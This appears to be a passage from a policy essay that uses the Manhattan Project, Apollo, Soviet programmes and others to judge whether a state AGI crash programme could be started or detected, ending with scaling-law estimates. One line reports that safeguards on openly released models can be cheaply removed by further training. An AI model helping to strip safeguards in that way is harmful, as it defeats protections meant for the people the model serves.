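| November 1940 | $40,000, for one contract | Mainly Fermi's group at Columbia |
| By November 1941 | About $300,000, for 16 projects | Researchers at a dozen universities, companies and institutes |
| October 1939 to September 1942, in total | About $15 million | The same network, growing quickly in 1942 |
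| September 1942 to August 1945 | About $1.8 billion | Just over 125,000 at the peak in June 1944, not counting several thousand military staff |

In late 1941 the US government was spending more than ten times as much on one radar laboratory at MIT as on all its uranium research. MIRI reports that Grace concluded the presidential committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. A famous scientist's warning and a presidential committee were therefore poor evidence that a crash programme had begun or was even about to begin.

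### How the critical mass changed the question

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, supplied the missing argument in early 1940. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus. Physicists had mostly been thinking about natural uranium, which is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that fissions easily. Ord reports that in 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot's, published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back.

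Frisch asked Peierls what would happen with a lump of pure uranium-235. The calculation, in Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, starts with the average distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission:

*ℓ = 1 / (n × σ)*

Here *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and *σ* is the fission cross-section, each nucleus's effective size as a target. Nobody had measured *σ* for fast neutrons in uranium-235, so they assumed 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which makes ℓ about 2.6 cm. If each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, the critical radius is 0.8 times ℓ, or 2.1 cm, and a sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams. They suggested a bomb of about one kilogram.

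They also explained why the chain reaction had to be fast. With slow neutrons, each step would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, and the uranium would blow itself apart before releasing much energy. With fast neutrons, each step takes a few billionths of a second, so a large part of the energy is released before the uranium blows apart.

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was much too low. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms and attributes the error to an overestimate of the cross-section. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, an error of roughly a factor of four in the radius became an error of more than a factor of seventy in the mass. Their argument still held, and Reed called their analysis fundamentally sound in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024).

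Their sketch of a factory shows why. They estimated that 100,000 separating tubes would produce 100 grams of fairly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, the material for a one-kilogram bomb would take ten days and for a 46-kilogram bomb fifteen months, but a bomb needing a ton would take 27 years. The amount actually needed was small enough to make a bomb feasible. A government now had a quantity to produce, a type of machine that might produce it, and a rough idea of how many machines to build. In the non-technical part, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces, the two men said they could not reliably estimate the cost but called it "certainly not prohibitive".

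The British government set up the MAUD committee to investigate. In July 1941 it reported that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, and that a plant producing ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than forty times that, according to Ord, and the operating cost per bomb was about seventy times the estimate. The optimistic estimates may have helped the project, since a proposal costing nearly a billion dollars would have been harder to approve in 1941.

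Briggs filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, the head of the Birmingham physics department, flew to America to find out why nobody had replied, and enlisted the influential Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence. Smyth describes a wider change of mind as the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the work three times between May and November 1941, new measurements of uranium-235 came in, and two American scientists visited Britain. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took the British findings to Roosevelt that autumn and got his agreement to a larger programme. Officials announced the programme's reorganisation just before the December attack on Pearl Harbor.

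Almost all of the $15 million in the table came in the ten months that followed. The Army took charge of the project during 1942, and from September Leslie Groves led it and obtained the highest priority for materials. Scientific opinion had shifted over about half a year, while spending rose fiftyfold and then a hundredfold.

Ord estimates that about 60% of the project's money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where workers separated uranium-235, about 20% to Hanford in Washington State, where they made plutonium in reactors, and only 4% to Los Alamos. Because workers left so often, about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point, an estimate Ord takes from the historian Alex Wellerstein. Only 6,000 to 10,000 of them were scientists, and no amount of money could have produced many more good ones by 1945.

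### Scoring 1932, 1939 and 1942

Levin and Maas say the roadmap for nuclear weapons had become clear by 1942, but they don't apply their six signals to the history. The scores below are judgements based on what the best-informed scientists knew at each date.

| Signal | 1932 | End of 1939 | September 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | Absent: nobody knew of fission | Partial: a chain reaction looked possible, but nobody had a workable bomb | Strong: make uranium-235 or plutonium, then bring a critical mass together quickly |
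| Production function | Absent | Almost absent: Peierls had a formula for the critical mass but no reliable numbers to put in it | Partial: planners had estimates of material and cost, some of them badly wrong |
| Capital intensiveness | Low | Low: the next step needed a few thousand dollars' worth of materials | Very high |
| Parallelism | Absent | Weak: several ideas, none at the scale of a factory | Strong |
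| Feedback speed | Fast experiments, but no bomb problem to test | Fast | Mixed: quick laboratory tests, slow factories |
| Behaviour of key actors | Nothing unusual | Mixed: secrecy in Europe, little American money | Strong for insiders, mostly hidden from outsiders |

The project's use of parallel methods changed the most. In 1942 the Americans could try to separate uranium-235 with centrifuges, with magnets, or by gaseous diffusion, which forces a gas through porous barriers. They could also make plutonium in a reactor, using graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons, and then extract it chemically. They abandoned the centrifuges after practical trouble. Gaseous diffusion and magnetic separation each took about a quarter of the project's budget. Late in the war the project added thermal diffusion and ran the three remaining separation methods in sequence, because each worked best at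 a different stage of enrichment.

The uranium and plutonium routes had few steps in common, so a failure in one would not stop the other. That mattered because the 1942 roadmap had missed a serious problem. Reactor-made plutonium contained an impurity that would set it off too early in a simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. The designers had to squeeze the plutonium with precisely shaped explosives instead, a very difficult technique called implosion. Ord suggests that they might have abandoned plutonium if they had foreseen the problem. Yet the plutonium route cost about a third as much as the uranium route and produced more bombs.

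Two of the six signals did not fit the theory, so a checklist that required all six would have excluded the Manhattan Project. The cost estimate in the production function was too low by a factor of forty, but the sprint still succeeded because the United States could afford the difference. Feedback was also slower in 1942 than in 1939. A tabletop experiment took days, but the builders of a gaseous diffusion plant had to wait years to learn whether it would work at full scale, and nobody tested a bomb until July 1945. The project made up for slow feedback by building several things at once.

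From about July 1941, an official with the MAUD report could probably have used the signals to anticipate the events of 1942. The report contained most of a roadmap and a quantity to aim for. Even then, the conclusion was not obvious. The National Academy's reviewers were more cautious than the British, and German officials who considered much of the same physics in 1942 decided that a bomb was not worth pursuing during the war.

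Outsiders could not have tracked progress toward the bomb from published research. Weart lists the discoveries that led to it, and the last published ones date from 1939. Those left unpublished include the critical mass of uranium-235, the use of plutonium and the suitability of carbon in reactors, all from the spring of 1940. Someone scoring the field from a library in 1942 would have given it roughly the same scores as in 1939. The only signal still available to outsiders was the behaviour of scientists and governments.

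### Who noticed

While journals were still open, Soviet scientists learned a good deal from them. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941) argued that a chain reaction was possible and urged military work on it, citing recent research, most of it foreign.

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes fissions without a neutron to trigger it, was serving as a lieutenant in 1942. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a secret weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

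He was right, but the silence was weaker evidence than it appears in the story. Breit's committee was part of a wider system for censoring any research of military interest. Physicists were also leaving for radar and other war work, so they had less to publish. Time magazine reported that secrecy had cut the *Physical Review* from two issues a month to one. The journal would probably have shrunk even without a bomb project. The complete disappearance of fission, which had been one of the most active subjects in physics, was stronger evidence because censors needed a reason to remove it.

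The publication blackout could not reveal how big the programme was. It began in the United States in mid-1940, when the government had spent only a few thousand dollars on uranium. The crash programme began in 1942, the year Flerov inferred that one existed, so anyone who had drawn the same conclusion when the blackout began would have been two years early.

It may not have changed much either. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen the letter. Soviet intelligence already had better information, because John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, had passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. Ord estimates that Moscow received it at about the same time as the American scientists did, and perhaps slightly earlier.

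Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme, gave the Soviets far more. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and passed on detailed documents about the implosion bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, reviewed about 3,000 pages of stolen material in 1944. The Soviets had learned from espionage in 1943 that reactors could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium. Estimates of the time they saved range from one to two years, and Richard Rhodes, a historian of the bomb, favours two.

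The Soviet Union knew the main British findings in 1941 but did not immediately mount a matching effort. It was fighting a German invasion, and in 1943 its bomb project still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The project expanded greatly after Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked.

Attempts to hide information also produced clues. Groves released Smyth's official history in August 1945 to mark the limit of what scientists could say. The first version mentioned reactor poisoning, the build-up of waste products that can stop a reactor. Officials deleted the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

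German scientists missed several things, partly because of the blackout. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low, so graphite would work in a reactor. Szilard and George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, got Fermi to keep the result quiet. The Germans later got the same measurement wrong and relied on scarce heavy water for the rest of the war. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but Ord finds evidence that the Germans never considered a fast-neutron bomb, and they didn't try the most efficient reactor layout until February 1945.

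They might also have overlooked the figure. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and it seems that nobody who needed the information noticed. The Soviets took three years to find the American neptunium paper, and found it only because spies had told them that plutonium mattered. People can make use of an open publication or a suspicious silence only if they already know what to look for.

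### A rival that was not racing

The Allies had some evidence for their fear of a German bomb. By April 1940 the Uranium Committee had heard that a large part of a Berlin research institute was working on uranium. That report was good evidence of a research programme, but it gave little indication of whether Germany would build factories.

Germany decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. In early 1942 its army concluded that nuclear research would not affect the war soon enough and gave up control of the project. In June Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer came to believe that no bomb would be ready in time, and the government kept funding reactor research at a modest level. The United States began its all-out effort three months after that briefing.

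The Allies could have looked harder for a German bomb programme. Ord finds it surprising how little they spied on Germany before 1944, especially since they repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian heavy-water plant that supplied its reactor research. In 1942, German scientists published their own discovery of neptunium, two years after the American paper on the same element had caused alarm. A government racing to make plutonium would probably have stopped them, although the scientists might have failed to see the connection to a bomb, as the Berkeley physicists had. Nobody seems to have applied Flerov's reasoning in reverse and treated the publication as evidence against a German race for the bomb.

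Alsos, an American intelligence mission, followed the advancing troops and searched for German scientists and documents. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared a German bomb. When James Chadwick told him late that year that the Germans had given up, Rotblat resigned. He is usually named as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

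Everyone else carried on, and the project had acquired other purposes. The war with Japan continued. Some officials wanted to end it before the Soviet Union could claim a share in the settlement, or to gain a stronger bargaining position against Moscow in Europe. The project had spent just over half of all its money during 1944. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. By then the programme no longer depended on the belief that had started it, so correcting that belief was not enough to stop it.

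### What one case can show

Ord calls the bomb something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers in the war tried to develop one. Britain led on theory in 1941 and later merged its work into the American project. Japan's effort reached about 100 researchers. The Soviet Union kept its programme small even though it knew what its allies were doing, and Germany decided against a crash programme. So a government could have much of the science, or know that a rival was working on the bomb, without rushing to build one. The five cases are not independent, however, because the Americans relied on British theory and the Soviets took results from both countries.

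The Manhattan Project shows that an enemy can fail to notice an effort involving 125,000 workers, since the news of Hiroshima astonished German scientists. It also shows that a determined spy service can get past remote sites and strict rules. But one case can't show how often either happens, or how many secret programmes have never been found.

The war also made the project unusually easy to hide. It gave scientists an accepted reason to stop publishing and workers a reason not to ask questions. The whole project cost about as much as nine days of American war spending. In peacetime, a programme that took 0.4% of GDP would be a much larger share of the government's budget, so it would be harder to hide.

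## Other state programmes and the limits of the nuclear comparison

Besides the bomb, the table covers six state programmes, two of which aimed at machine intelligence. The Apollo figures come from Deborah Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The figures for the Soviet Moon programme come from *A secret uncovered* by Siddiqi (2004), who found a draft of the programme's founding decree in a Russian archive. The other costs are round numbers.

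| Programme | Aim | Cost | Duration | Secrecy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (US) | Land people on the Moon and bring them back | $19.4 billion, about 0.4% of GDP at its peak | 1960–1973 | Public | Six landings from 1969 |
| Soviet crewed Moon programme | Land a cosmonaut by 1967–68 | Roughly $7.2 billion by January 1973, against about $4 billion planned | 1964–1974 | Secret, then denied until 1989 | All four launches of the rocket failed |
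| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | Machine intelligence for military use | About $1 billion | 1983–1993 | Public plan | Useful by-products, main aim missed |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason and understand ordinary language | About $400 million | 1982–1992 | Public | Prototypes that few people wanted |
| Biopreparat (USSR) | Biological weapons, under civilian cover | No reliable total | About 1973–1992 | Secret, and in breach of a treaty | Made weapons; defectors exposed it |
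| Human Genome Project (US-led) | Read the human DNA sequence | About $3 billion | 1990–2003 | Public | Finished two years early |

### Who was fooled, and for how long

The Soviet leadership misjudged Apollo even though the programme was public. Day and Siddiqi (2003), in *Moon in the Crosshairs*, found no evidence that Moscow took President Kennedy's 1961 promise of a landing seriously. Soviet officials probably thought he was bluffing. American news reports slowly changed their minds, but a May 1964 launch that put a dummy Apollo spacecraft into orbit alarmed them most, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. That August Nikita Khrushchev approved the secret decree. A government that is bluffing can make a speech as easily as one that means it, so Kennedy's speech was weak evidence of American intent, and the launch was much stronger evidence.

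American analysts had a harder problem. In April 1963 the Soviets had no landing programme yet, and the CIA's Board of National Estimates had no evidence of one, but the board thought it more likely than not that they would try to beat or closely match Apollo. That summer, satellites photographed barracks for construction workers at the Soviet launch range in Kazakhstan. By April 1964 photo-interpreters had recognised a large new launch complex there, and in September they saw workers digging a pit for its first pad. Yet in January 1965, five months after the decree, the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets were probably not aiming to land before Apollo.

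The analysts' reasoning was sensible, since to compete with Apollo the Soviets would have had to decide several years earlier and give the work high priority ever since. The Soviets had done neither, which is a large part of why they lost, but they had joined the race anyway. The analysts saw that starting so late would be foolish and inferred that the Soviets hadn't started. The photographs couldn't correct this mistake because they showed the size of the site but not its purpose, and a rocket that big might have been meant for a space station.

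Day and Siddiqi judge that the CIA tracked the Soviet Moon programme's schedule surprisingly well overall. The programme's rocket exploded on its pad on 3 July 1969, and President Nixon read about it in his daily briefing two days later. After Apollo 11, however, Soviet officials said they had never been competing, and many Western journalists believed them for almost twenty years. Becky Little describes how MIT engineers came across the Soviet lunar lander by accident, which led to a front-page New York Times story in December 1989. The Soviet journalist Yaroslav Golovanov remarked that the secrecy was first meant to keep the country ahead and later served to hide that it had fallen behind.

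Biopreparat, a Soviet network of institutes and factories, also fooled governments. The Soviet Union set it up after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, officially to make vaccines and medicines. The wider weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists accepted that explanation. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

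A launch pad for a Moon rocket is easy to recognise, but a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Even a sharp photograph of a Biopreparat site therefore gave almost no evidence of which it was. As with the atomic bomb, it took someone who had worked inside to explain what the buildings were for.

### Sprints that started too early or too late

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project at an open conference in 1981. Other governments reacted years before it had produced a machine they could evaluate. Britain set up its Alvey programme for advanced computing, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the Japanese challenge to help win support for Strategic Computing. Japanese engineers built parallel computers designed for logical reasoning, but ordinary commercial machines improved so quickly that the specialised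 ones had little use.

DARPA's planners promised a driverless military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. They set a schedule for the advances in vision, speech and reasoning that these would need, but researchers couldn't keep to it.

Both projects had a roadmap of sub-problems, the first of Levin and Maas's signals, but solving those sub-problems would not have achieved the goal. An outsider assessing either project in 1983 might well have counted its roadmap as a sign of readiness. The bomb's planners could check their roadmap against measured properties of uranium, but nobody had comparable measurements for machine intelligence.

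However, neither project was a sprint by Levin and Maas's standard. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year, and 0.4% of American GDP in 1983 was more than 100 times that. The two cases show that governments can misjudge the science, but they don't show that governments would spend Manhattan-scale sums as a result.

American energy research after the 1973 oil embargo, the third case in Stine's comparison, is a better guide to what heavy government funding can achieve. Between 1975 and 1980 the government spent an average of $7 billion a year on it in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's average and more than the Manhattan Project's $4 billion. President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war". But people wanted energy to be secure, cheap and clean, and these aims often conflicted. The new technologies also had to find buyers, and they lost their market when oil prices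 fell. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported plants too risky for industry, closed in 1986. Stine concludes that the bomb and Apollo differed from energy research in having a single concrete goal and a government customer. AI today is closer to energy research on both points.

The Soviet Moon programme had a concrete goal and a government customer, and Apollo proved that the goal was feasible. It failed because it started late, lacked money and was badly organised. To save time and money, the engineers launched their rocket without ever testing its whole first stage on the ground. In 1967 two rival designers won approval to develop a competing Moon rocket. Levin and Maas treat parallel approaches as an advantage. They were one in the Manhattan Project, where a single director could move money between them, but the Soviet designers had to compete with each other for funding.

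The Human Genome Project is the only programme in the table that turned into a race between a state and a company. In 1998 Celera, a new American firm, announced that it would sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the public project's cost. The public scientists sped up, and the two sides announced rough drafts together in June 2000. Throughout the race the public project released its data within a day or so, partly to stop companies from patenting it. So competing with a company doesn't always push a state towards secrecy. But the project stayed open partly because its leaders wanted everybody to have the result, and a government seeking a military advantage from AGI would not want that.

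### False alarms

In the late 1950s many American experts were convinced that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles. The 1961 intelligence estimate found that it had four, at a single site, when the United States had about forty. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount this "missile gap" in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), relying on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser. Analysts in the Army and Navy doubted the gap but were sidelined. Belfield and Ruhl compare the episode to the mistaken fear of a German bomb. They argue that in both cases the United States rushed to beat a rival that wasn't rushing, and brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner.

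Belfield and Ruhl think a sprint is sometimes justified. They say the physicists of 1942 were right to press ahead, given what they knew at the time. They object to what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up poorly matched to the threat a state actually faces. To avoid it, they propose better intelligence and more attention to dissenters.

The Moon race also shows that a government racing an imaginary rival may create a real one. In 1961 the CIA could not tell Kennedy whether the Soviets were heading for the Moon, and they weren't. Day and Siddiqi say he chose the goal to dispel an impression of American weakness. By 1963, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race*, much of the Western political and media elite had decided that the race was a fraud. They were right until 1964, when Apollo drew the Soviets in. Sceptics who have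 correctly dismissed a race therefore need to keep checking whether one has begun.

Rivals do not always respond to each other so neatly. A War on the Rocks article on arms races recommends three Cold War studies prompted by concern that thinking in terms of action and reaction had badly distorted American nuclear policy.

Belfield and Ruhl think AI is especially prone to false alarms, because software is harder to verify than missiles. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warned that a state could fake an advance and lead its rivals to pursue something impossible. In 2022 they dismissed talk of an "AI gap" with China, pointing to American dominance in chips, research and talent. That argument is weaker now that the best Chinese labs have come closer. However, the quality of Chinese models is not evidence that Beijing is racing to build AGI, and some of the people who claim it is have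 money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies used the threat of Chinese competition to argue for lighter regulation and military contracts, though it accepts that some of them sincerely believe in the threat.

### The cases nobody cites

Calls for a new Manhattan Project depend on people forgetting most other state programmes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Alex Wellerstein found that, in a large collection of digitised books, phrases such as "a Manhattan Project for" were rare during the Cold War and became more common after the Soviet Union fell. People had already called for Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power and nutritional supplements when he wrote. He notes that few of them invoke the American War on Cancer, which looks like a failure because cancer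 still kills so many people, even though it produced much knowledge and many cancers are now treatable.

Suppose states launch ten crash programmes, three succeed, and only those three become famous. Anyone who studies only the famous ones will see a success rate of 100% instead of 30%. They will also notice that all three had a roadmap, a large budget and a deadline, and may conclude that these caused the success. But if the seven failures had them too, these features don't help predict which programmes will work. The two computing projects are a warning against that conclusion, since both had a roadmap and a deadline.

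Like the history of the bomb, the table leaves out any secret programme that nobody has found. The cases are also not a random sample, so counting the successes would not give the odds for the next programme. But Biopreparat shows that a state can hide a programme of tens of thousands of people in peacetime.

### No test, and an unfinished science

Levin and Maas relied on a comparison with nuclear physics that Martin and Halina made in 2019 in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. Martin and Halina argued that the remaining work on the bomb in 1942 was difficult but clearly defined, whereas AI researchers had no comparable theory of intelligence. They also argued that AGI had no equivalent of the Trinity test of July 1945, after which everyone involved knew they had succeeded. They added that scientists who study animal minds can't agree on good tests of general intelligence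 either.

A government might answer that it doesn't need a theory, since engineers built steam engines long before anyone had worked out thermodynamics. It could also set a practical goal, such as AI that does the work of a lab's research staff, and measure whether research gets faster, without needing a definition that satisfies philosophers.

Events since 2019 support the first half of this answer. Companies have made AI far more capable and general, largely by scaling up, while still lacking a theory of intelligence. Immature theory is therefore no longer a good reason to assume that money can't buy progress, though this doesn't prove that scaling leads to AGI.

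The point about testing has held up better. Officials could meet a practical goal and still disagree about whether they had AGI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises continuously. An unfinished AI programme, unlike an unfinished bomb, may already be useful for hacking or logistics. A government could therefore keep funding the next step without ever deciding to sprint, so there might be no decision date for outsiders to find.

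The science also looks less mature if the goal is AGI that people can trust. In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, van Merwijk (2022) imagined a project to build AGI that reliably does what its makers intend. He doubted that even very large sums would be enough, because researchers did not share an understanding of the problem, let alone a roadmap. A commenter contrasted this with the uranium bomb, whose theory was so solid that nobody tested the design before Hiroshima. If van Merwijk is right, a state could be on course to build AGI without knowing how to control it.

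### Companies in charge

In 1942 the US government owned the bomb project and was its only customer. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are all private. Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, stresses companies' aims for the technology. Nuclear-armed states try to keep every weapon secure and under their control, a standard the Pentagon calls surety, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as they can. The executives who decide what to release are accountable to investors rather than voters.

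The historian Adam Tooze attributes the difference to political economy. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he describes today's dangerous technologies as "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He traces this to the decades after the Cold War, when research spending shifted from the public to the private sector. He also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. If a government halted the AI boom, it might cause one. A secret takeover of the leading labs would run a similar risk if investors found out, so officials have a reason for caution that Roosevelt did not.

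The contrast is real, but the Manhattan Project also relied on private companies. A South China Morning Post commentary that is otherwise hostile to the comparison notes that DuPont and Chrysler worked on the project as contractors under federal control. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of that money went to private companies, which tried to keep Washington alarmed. Private ownership therefore doesn't rule out a state programme, but it makes one run through contracts more likely than one based in a new town like Los Alamos.

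Customers are a bigger obstacle. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who point out that neither the bomb nor Apollo needed individuals and firms to adopt anything. A lab would lose the sales that help pay for its computers if it went entirely secret, but it would keep that income if it continued to serve the public while doing secret work for the state.

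The growth of private spending since 2020 has made the objection stronger, but companies have weakened it slightly by limiting or delaying access to some models. Gibbons mentions that Anthropic at first shared its model Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users, so that they could fix security weaknesses, and that OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. These steps are modest, as she says, but a model that only selected organisations can use is easier to imagine inside a state programme than one that anyone can download.

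### A technology that spreads

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity shift the balance of power by spreading through whole economies, often over decades. The countries that gain most are those with enough engineers to apply the technology throughout the economy, whether or not they invented it. If AI follows this pattern, developing it first matters less than a Manhattan-style programme implies. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* applies similar reasoning to Aschenbrenner's forecast, pointing out that no government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity, even though every tank and missile needs electricity to work or to be made.

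In the LessWrong comments on that essay, one reader replied that governments would surely take effective control of AGI once it existed, even if they had been too slow to organise a project to build it. Another reply is that states have run secret crash programmes inside general-purpose fields when they wanted one particular thing badly enough. British codebreakers built the Colossus computers during the Second World War, and the government kept them secret for about thirty years while commercial computing developed.

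In Ding's historical cases, people had to learn to use the technology, which is why skilled workers mattered so much. An AGI could do some of that adapting itself, so the first country to have it might turn its lead into an advantage faster than earlier inventors did. Both this possibility and the assumption that AGI would spread at the pace of electricity are speculative.

The spread of openly released models has strengthened Ding's side of the argument. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that very little can prevent a model's wider use once a company releases it openly. Anyone can also cheaply remove the model's safeguards with further training. A state could hardly monopolise a capability that is already in circulation, though it could still try to monopolise capabilities that have not yet been released.

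### What each comparison recommends

Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which began in private hands, grew piecemeal, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Somebody who thinks of the grid will look for standards and regulators rather than the general and budget that Los Alamos brings to mind. The nuclear comparison can also be used to argue against a sprint. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Ferguson (2026) believes that the race between America and China resembles the nuclear one, and concludes that they need the kind of doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War.

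Maas warns that metaphors can steer AI policy, but cause and effect are hard to separate because politicians often know what they want before they choose a comparison. When the Trump White House likened its Genesis Mission, an AI programme led by the Department of Energy, to the Manhattan Project, it may just have wanted a flattering comparison. Tooze thinks the comparison appeals because it sounds both urgent and reassuring. Americans know how the Manhattan Project ended, and most remember it as a success.

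Martin and Halina accept one worrying likeness. They expect the people who build advanced AI to have as little say in how governments use it as the Manhattan Project's scientists had over the bomb. The Franck Report of June 1945, written by a group of those scientists, predicted a nuclear arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, but officials went ahead anyway.

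## Measurements of whether money can buy faster progress

Martin and Halina judged in 2019 that AI research was too immature for a crash programme. Checking whether that is still true requires measuring how AI progress responds to money, which is the subject of Levin and Maas's five technical signals. By late 2026, outsiders could measure the spending fairly well, because most of the companies involved publish accounts or have to show them to investors. Outsiders knew much less about what the spending achieves.

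### Roadmaps

In 2009 a small workshop of AGI researchers drew up what Gruetzemacher and Paradice, in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, call the first roadmap to AGI. The organisers had hoped for a single route, but they ended up with many possible routes and no way to tell in advance which was easiest. The participants struggled to agree on a direction because each already had a design for an AGI and favoured the roadmap that suited it. A 2016 roadmap covered the training of an AGI from beginning to end but had no concrete proposals for some of the hardest tasks.

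Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed mapping many possible routes to AGI instead of a single one. In their plan, 15 to 20 experts would spend four half-day sessions drawing a network of technologies and milestones. A government could use such a map to compare routes, but couldn't use it to divide up a budget unless the experts also agreed on which routes were likely to work.

Reaching the milestones may not show how much progress has been made either. Video games, reading and school-level tasks made up more than half of the 2009 roadmap. AI systems made some of their most impressive advances in these areas over the next ten years, but Gruetzemacher and Paradice still found it debatable how much true progress this was.

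OpenAI has since set itself the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which partly avoids the problem. If that worked, nobody would need a list of sub-problems in advance, because the automated researcher could help find them. It would also be easier to check whether OpenAI had met this goal than whether it had built AGI. But some prominent researchers think that building on language models is the wrong method. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they get. If he is right, an automated researcher built from language models would have to discover a different approach to AI, and nobody can predict when that would happen.

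At least one leading company has a roadmap with dates, but there isn't one of the kind Levin and Maas asked for, in which experts broadly agree on which problems remain.

### What scaling laws predict

The production function looks better at first, because researchers have fitted equations to it. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, fitted this formula in 2022:

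*L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of model parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss remaining with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues found that *E* was about 1.69, *A* 406, *B* 411, α 0.34 and β 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so the formula relates the compute a government could buy to the loss it would get.

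| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the loss that training can remove. The constants depend on the data and on how researchers fit the curve. Finding 140 trillion tokens of good text would be a separate problem. Still, this relation is far more definite than anything the bomb's planners had for costs in 1942.

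Officials could use the formula to estimate the price of better prediction, but they would want to know the price of AGI. A model with a loss of 1.94 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens, and at 1.81 the number is about six. Nobody could work out from that difference whether the larger model could run a research project or find flaws in a bank's software.

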